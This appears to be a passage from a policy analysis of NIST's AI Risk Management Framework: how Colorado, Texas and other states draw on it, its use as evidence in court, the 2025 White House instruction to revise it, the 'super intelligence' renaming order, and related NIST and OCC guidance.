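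The main argument against the repeal is that deployers no longer have to look for discrimination. Under the new act, a rejected loan applicant can learn why the lender refused them and ask a person to reconsider, but can't see a gap in approval rates between groups. Only the lender has the data to calculate those rates, and the act doesn't require it to do so. State anti-discrimination law still applies, and the act provides for dividing fault between developer and deployer, but someone has to notice the pattern before they can sue over it.

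The new act specifies who can act on a bad result, which NIST's framework leaves open. The human reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, be trained for the job and not simply default to the system's output. But this authority covers only the individual decision, so a reviewer could keep approving wrongly rejected applicants without being able to suspend the model.

### Texas: following the profile is not enough

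Texas's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly bans specific conduct, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide or crime. It does not require a risk programme. Unequal results are not enough to prove intent, so the lender's 14-point gap would not by itself break this law. Companies that are careless but don't mean to discriminate therefore need a defence less than they would have in Colorado.

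The defence is in the chapter that the bill added to the state's business code, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025). A court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant "discovers a violation" in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial testing
- following guidelines from state agencies
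- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework

A defendant that follows the profile must also find the violation to have the defence. Following the profile isn't always necessary, because a company that discovers a violation through testing has the defence even if it hasn't followed the profile.

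*Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey of these laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, omits the discovery condition and describes the Texas defence as available to companies that comply with NIST's framework. The statute names NIST's generative AI profile, but the framework itself would almost certainly count as "another" recognised framework, which matters to a lender whose scoring model isn't generative.

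| | Colorado, 2024 act | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company find the violation? | Yes | Yes |
| Must it fix the violation to use the defence? | Yes | The clause doesn't require it |
| Must it follow a risk framework? | Yes | Only if it relies on internal review |
| Which framework? | NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 together, or an alternative | The Generative AI Profile, or another recognised framework |
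| Presumption of reasonable care | Only for companies that met their other duties | For everyone, unless rebutted |

The phrase "substantially complies" will be hard to apply because the profile marks none of its suggested actions as a minimum. A court would have to decide how many are enough and whether a company can leave out the ones that don't suit its system.

Texas also has a cure provision. The attorney general must notify a company of a violation and wait 60 days before suing, and can't sue if the company fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies as needed. The defence is probably most valuable when a violation can't be cured, since the penalty is then $80,000 to $200,000 per violation. The defence clause doesn't specify whether the company must discover the violation before the attorney general does. A court might well decide that it must, because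 otherwise the official notice could count as the "feedback" that led to the discovery.

Records kept under the framework could also help a Texas company respond to the attorney general. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, data, known limitations and monitoring after deployment, as well as the metrics the company uses. A company that has done the work under the framework's Map and Measure functions will already have most of this information.

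### What "most recent version" means

Because Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, NIST can change the state's standard without a vote in the legislature. If NIST published a substantially different version, a company that had built its internal review around the July 2024 text would have to compare its practices with the new text to know whether it could still rely on that review. The statute provides no transition period and does not specify whether the relevant version is the one in force when the violation happened, when the company found it or when the case reached court.

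The White House told NIST in 2025 to revise the framework, and any change that reached the profile would also affect the Texas law. If NIST withdrew the profile, a defendant could argue that the last published version was still the most recent. The defendant could also rely on another recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001, so the clause does not depend on the profile alone.

Colorado's 2024 act also referred to the "latest version" of the framework. If a law named a fixed edition instead, companies would know exactly which text applied, but the state would be tied to advice that ages quickly. Citing the latest version gives legislators newer guidance, with the risk that federal officials may change it in ways they dislike.

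### Montana, California, New York and the 2026 bills

Other states require less. According to Fryc, Montana's SB 212 applies only to AI in critical infrastructure and requires deployers to have a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account. California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, requires developers to disclose whether and how far they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to disclose how they handle such standards.

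A disclosure rule doesn't require a developer to follow any particular standard. A developer that honestly discloses that it uses very little of NIST's framework complies as fully as one that uses all of it. Still, outsiders can check a developer's conduct against a published statement more easily than against a bare claim of "alignment".

Fryc also listed bills pending in 2026, before Colorado's repeal. Frontier-model bills in Illinois, Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska would go further than California's law by requiring companies to adopt a framework that incorporates outside standards. Like California's law, they refer to standards generally, without naming NIST. Under Washington's HB 2157, which is closer to Colorado's original approach, a company that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would be presumed to have complied with the law. New York's S 1169 would require a risk policy that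 conforms to NIST's framework or to another standard the attorney general designates.

Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would give the most valuable protection, because they would shield companies from product liability suits, while Colorado and Texas offered protection only against the state. In exchange for that shield, the three bills would require developers to test and audit their systems in line with industry best practices and send the attorney general a data sheet on each system's uses, training data and known risks. Deployers would need only a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards. That requirement looks too weak for the protection they would get, because a deployer could meet it with a well-written policy.

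### The framework as evidence in court

In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, which courts often judge by looking at industry standards. Fryc quotes a 2012 federal ruling, in a case against a cruise line, that advisory guidelines are admissible as evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive. Either an injured person or the company being sued could therefore cite the framework as evidence of whether the company was careful.

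Fryc also writes that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care. The article's citations don't support this. Its cases on industry standards date from 1994 to 2021, before the framework existed. Fryc cites the one newer case, a 2025 ruling in a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, to show that plaintiffs are suing over AI as a defective product. The prediction that courts will use the framework is plausible, but Fryc names no court that has done so.

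Even if a court admitted the framework as evidence, it might not learn much from it, because two lenders with very different risk tolerances could both show that they followed it. A plaintiff would also struggle to prove that following it was normal in the industry, because the evidence on adoption is limited.

Good records can also hurt the company that keeps them. Following industry standards usually helps a defendant facing punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. Fryc notes an exception from a 2008 Tennessee case for a company that followed the standards but knew of a remaining risk and neither warned people nor fixed it. If the lender measured its gap under MEASURE 2.11, judged it tolerable and carried on, its own records could be the plaintiff's strongest evidence. A badly advised company might conclude that it is safer not to measure. Colorado's 2024 defence and the Texas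 one both encourage measurement by rewarding companies for finding their own violations, but neither applies in a private lawsuit.

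## The federal revision, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, under which NIST had written the Generative AI Profile. NIST still listed the profile on its framework page in June 2026. The rescission could not undo the framework, because Congress had directed NIST by statute to create it.

A more direct challenge followed on 23 July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan contains more than 90 recommended actions, over 25 of which name NIST, according to NIST's slides for its advisory committee (NIST, 2026). One of these is for NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", as quoted from the copy of the plan in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The White House did not specify which passages it meant or what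 should replace them.

### The case for the deletions, and the objections

The instruction appears in the plan's section on free speech and "American values". The administration argued that AI will profoundly affect education, work and the media, so government policy must not interfere with free expression. It also wanted the AI systems the government buys to reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas". It gave no separate reason for any of the three subjects. *Trump AI Action Plan*, an article in the higher-education technology magazine EDUCAUSE Review, connects the instruction to a government-wide effort to end programmes on the same three subjects.

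The free-speech argument is strongest for misinformation. Somebody has to decide what counts as misinformation, and a company might suppress lawful opinions to follow even voluntary federal guidance, particularly once states have written it into law. The argument is much weaker for climate change, because measuring a training run's electricity use restricts nobody's speech.

The administration and NIST disagree about diversity, and neither has shown that it is right. NIST recommended diverse teams, arguing that they share ideas and assumptions more openly and so notice more problems. The administration's free-speech argument doesn't address this claim about managing risk, but NIST cited no study to support it.

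The administration is still interested in false content. In the plan, it also asks NIST to consider turning its programme on deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) into a formal guideline, and to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The administration therefore seems to object to "misinformation" as a label that officials could attach to Americans' speech.

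### How much text the instruction affects

The terms "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the framework's main text or in any of its 72 subcategories, so diversity is the only one of the three subjects with obvious wording for NIST to delete. The effect of the revision depends on whether NIST looks only for explicit mentions of the three subjects or for anything related to them.

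| Subject | Narrow reading | Broad reading could add |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Nothing in the main text | The information integrity risk in the Generative AI Profile |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | The heading of GOVERN 3, GOVERN 3.1, MAP 1.2, and scattered passages on diverse teams | MEASURE 2.11, on fairness and bias |
| Climate change | Nothing in the main text | MEASURE 2.12 and the profile's environmental risk |

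The clearest target is GOVERN 3, which asks organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they manage AI risks. Under GOVERN 3.1, a diverse team should inform decisions, but NIST's examples of diversity include disciplines, experience and expertise as well as demographics. NIST could delete the reference to demographics and still advise a lender to have a lawyer and a statistician review its credit model.

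GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies that define people's different roles in working with AI systems and overseeing them. It has nothing to do with workforce diversity, despite its place in the category. If NIST deleted all of GOVERN 3, it would also remove this provision, which bears directly on problems such as staff relying too much on a copilot.

MAP 1.2 calls for demographic diversity and broad expertise among the people who work out a system's purpose and setting. An appendix also lists experts in diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility among the many people who may help design a system. NIST could cut both references to diversity without altering the framework's structure.

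On a narrow reading, little would change for the lender in the earlier example, which would still evaluate fairness under MEASURE 2.11 and remain subject to anti-discrimination law. A broad reading would matter more, because NIST's explanation of fairness refers to "equality and equity", which an official might treat as a reference to diversity policy. If NIST went as far as deleting MEASURE 2.11, the lender could ignore its 14-point gap in approvals and still truthfully claim to have applied every subcategory. The White House's list does not include fairness or bias, so it did not ask for that deletion.

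MEASURE 2.12 calls for an organisation to assess and document the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing its models. Carbon emissions are an obvious measure, but a company could also assess water use or electricity demand on a strained local grid without taking a view on climate change. The framework also mentions the energy that computing consumes and possible harm to "the planet". An editor who removed only explicit references to climate change would leave all of these passages in place.

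Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) summarises the Generative AI Profile's warning that generative AI makes large disinformation and misinformation campaigns easier. It also repeats the profile's estimate that the carbon emissions from training one large language model can match those of 300 return flights from San Francisco to New York.

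It is unclear whether the instruction covers the profile. The White House named only the framework, and NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a page in its online Resource Center, describes the task as revising the "NIST AI RMF (1.0)", which suggests the 2023 document alone. But the profile's title begins with the framework's name, and it would be odd for an administration worried about the word "misinformation" to leave it in the companion document.

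NIST could easily delete the word from the profile, but deleting the whole information integrity risk would do more damage. The two fact-checking actions that would help the hospital catch false summaries are tagged only with that risk. NIST would have to retag them under confabulation or lose them, even though a false statement about a patient's medication has nothing to do with political speech. Any new version of the profile would also raise the Texas "most recent version" problem.

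None of these edits would address the criticism that the framework has little force. Companies could still ignore it or choose their own risk tolerance, and NIST would still need to deliver the evaluations of the framework's effectiveness that it promised in 2023.

### No draft after 16 months

NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the revised framework by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the instruction. Its slides of 27 March 2026 listed the revision under "Looking Ahead" without a date, but gave target months for the work on deepfakes. In June the framework page described version 1.0 as "being revised", and in August the Resource Center's notice said a revised version was "in progress".

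Deleting a few phrases should take far less time than the 18 months NIST spent on the original framework, so either the revision has been a low priority or NIST is planning something larger. The first is plausible because NIST has many other tasks under the Action Plan, but there is little evidence for either.

The version number should roughly indicate the size of the revision. NIST said in 2023 that it would number minor revisions 1.1, 1.2 and so on, change the first digit only for major ones, and record every change in a table. Removing the references to diversity would presumably produce version 1.1, and some advisers already use that number. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide on a website about risk templates, acknowledged that no such document had appeared but said that the four functions "remain intact". That is a reasonable guess, but NIST has published no new text to confirm it.

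Version 1.0 remains the current edition for companies and for the state laws that refer to it. In July 2026 NIST's online copy still contained GOVERN 3 in full, but the agency had changed some of the material around it. In January 2025 NIST directed readers of its framework page to a State Department profile on AI and human rights, which applied the same approach to governments and companies. By June 2026 the page no longer mentioned the profile.

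### "Super intelligence"

A second White House instruction may affect the framework's name. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, written for a professional association in privacy and AI governance, explains that the order covers websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing documents, and for now the new term covers the same technology as the old legal definition. The president's science and technology adviser had 60 days to propose a statutory definition and possible changes to existing law.

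By the following day NIST had renamed its general AI page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. The page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its original name, but new publications use "SI". On 24 November the agency requested comments on its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). If NIST names the revised framework the same way, it may well become the SI Risk Management Framework.

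State laws and company policies would still use the old name. A Texas defendant might then have to argue that a profile with a new title is the latest version of the one named in the statute. The defendant would probably win, because under the order both terms cover the same systems, but making the argument would be an avoidable expense.

### More specific guidance, mostly in draft

While the revision was pending, NIST worked on several documents that fill in details missing from the framework. The first was a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, published in December 2025 and open for comment until 30 January 2026. Despite its name, it is a profile of NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, not of the AI framework. It has three focus areas:

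- Secure: protecting an organisation's own AI systems from attack
- Defend: using AI to improve the organisation's security
- Thwart: preparing for attackers who use AI themselves

The AI framework covers security mainly as a property of the system under assessment. MEASURE 2.7, for instance, calls for evaluating a system's security and resilience. A company that uses no AI would have little reason to read the framework, but it still faces convincing AI-written phishing emails, which the profile covers under Thwart. Law firm Crowell & Moring's note *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that regulators and plaintiffs could come to use the profile as a benchmark of diligence.

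NIST is also writing "control overlays" for AI, and published an outline of them in January 2026. An overlay adapts safeguards from the agency's large cybersecurity catalogue to a particular situation. The overlays come close to the catalogue of safeguards that Ee and colleagues found missing from the AI framework, but they cover only cybersecurity, not problems such as unequal approval rates in lending.

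Only one of NIST's new documents is clearly a profile of the AI framework, and it is at an earlier stage. On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile is supposed to direct operators to specific risk management practices, which would help if NIST also ranked them by importance. Operators can't apply it yet because the concept note only describes what NIST intends to write.

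NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), announced on 7 August, deals with a gap in the Measure function. The AI RMF calls for organisations to have processes for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) but leaves the method open. According to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft provides a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. A lender could use it to plan the tests on its credit model more systematically, but because the lender supplies the objectives, a careless one could still test for the wrong thing.

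NIST has also begun to examine who should do what after an AI incident. In May 2026 it held a workshop on the subject with more than 400 participants, and in November it published the findings, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises. They cover cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's future work includes updating its incident response guidelines and clarifying how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. MANAGE 4.3 already calls for organisations to track and respond to incidents, but a hospital that finds a false summary also needs to know what its software vendor must do, which NIST has not yet specified.

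### Federal agencies and bank examiners

The Action Plan directs NIST to publish guidelines that help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for their own missions and for compliance with existing law. This gives agencies an alternative to the framework's full cycle of governing, mapping, measuring and managing. NIST's slides link the task to NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated evaluations that advises evaluators on making their tests valid, transparent and reproducible. An agency that followed the draft would have better evidence about how a system performs, but would still need its own process for deciding whether to use that system.

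The plan also credits the White House budget office with having reduced "onerous rules" from the Biden years on agencies' use of AI. But it proposes a new requirement that the government contract with developers of advanced language models only if they ensure that their systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". A developer that fails this test would lose the government as a customer, whereas ignoring NIST's framework has no direct penalty. However, objectivity will be at least as hard to measure as the fairness of a loan model.

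Financial regulators have produced their own guidance. In February 2026, the Treasury released a framework that adapts NIST's to financial services. Later that year, after the renaming order, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use "SI". The OCC framework's executive summary cites the order but doesn't mention NIST's framework.

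The OCC's document has sixteen components, including human oversight, testing and internal audit. It suggests that examiners classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. Under this approach, a simple program that can start payments may need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. NIST's framework also recommends that organisations set priorities by risk, but offers less help in deciding which systems come first.

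The biggest difference is that a bank examiner can review the result. If the lender in the earlier example were a national bank, an OCC examiner could ask what its loan copilot is allowed to do and who is accountable for it. The bank would not have to define a separate risk appetite for AI, and the document contains considerations for examiners rather than new legal duties. It mainly addresses generative systems and agents that can act on their own. The bank's conventional credit-scoring model would fall under the OCC's separate guidance on model risk.
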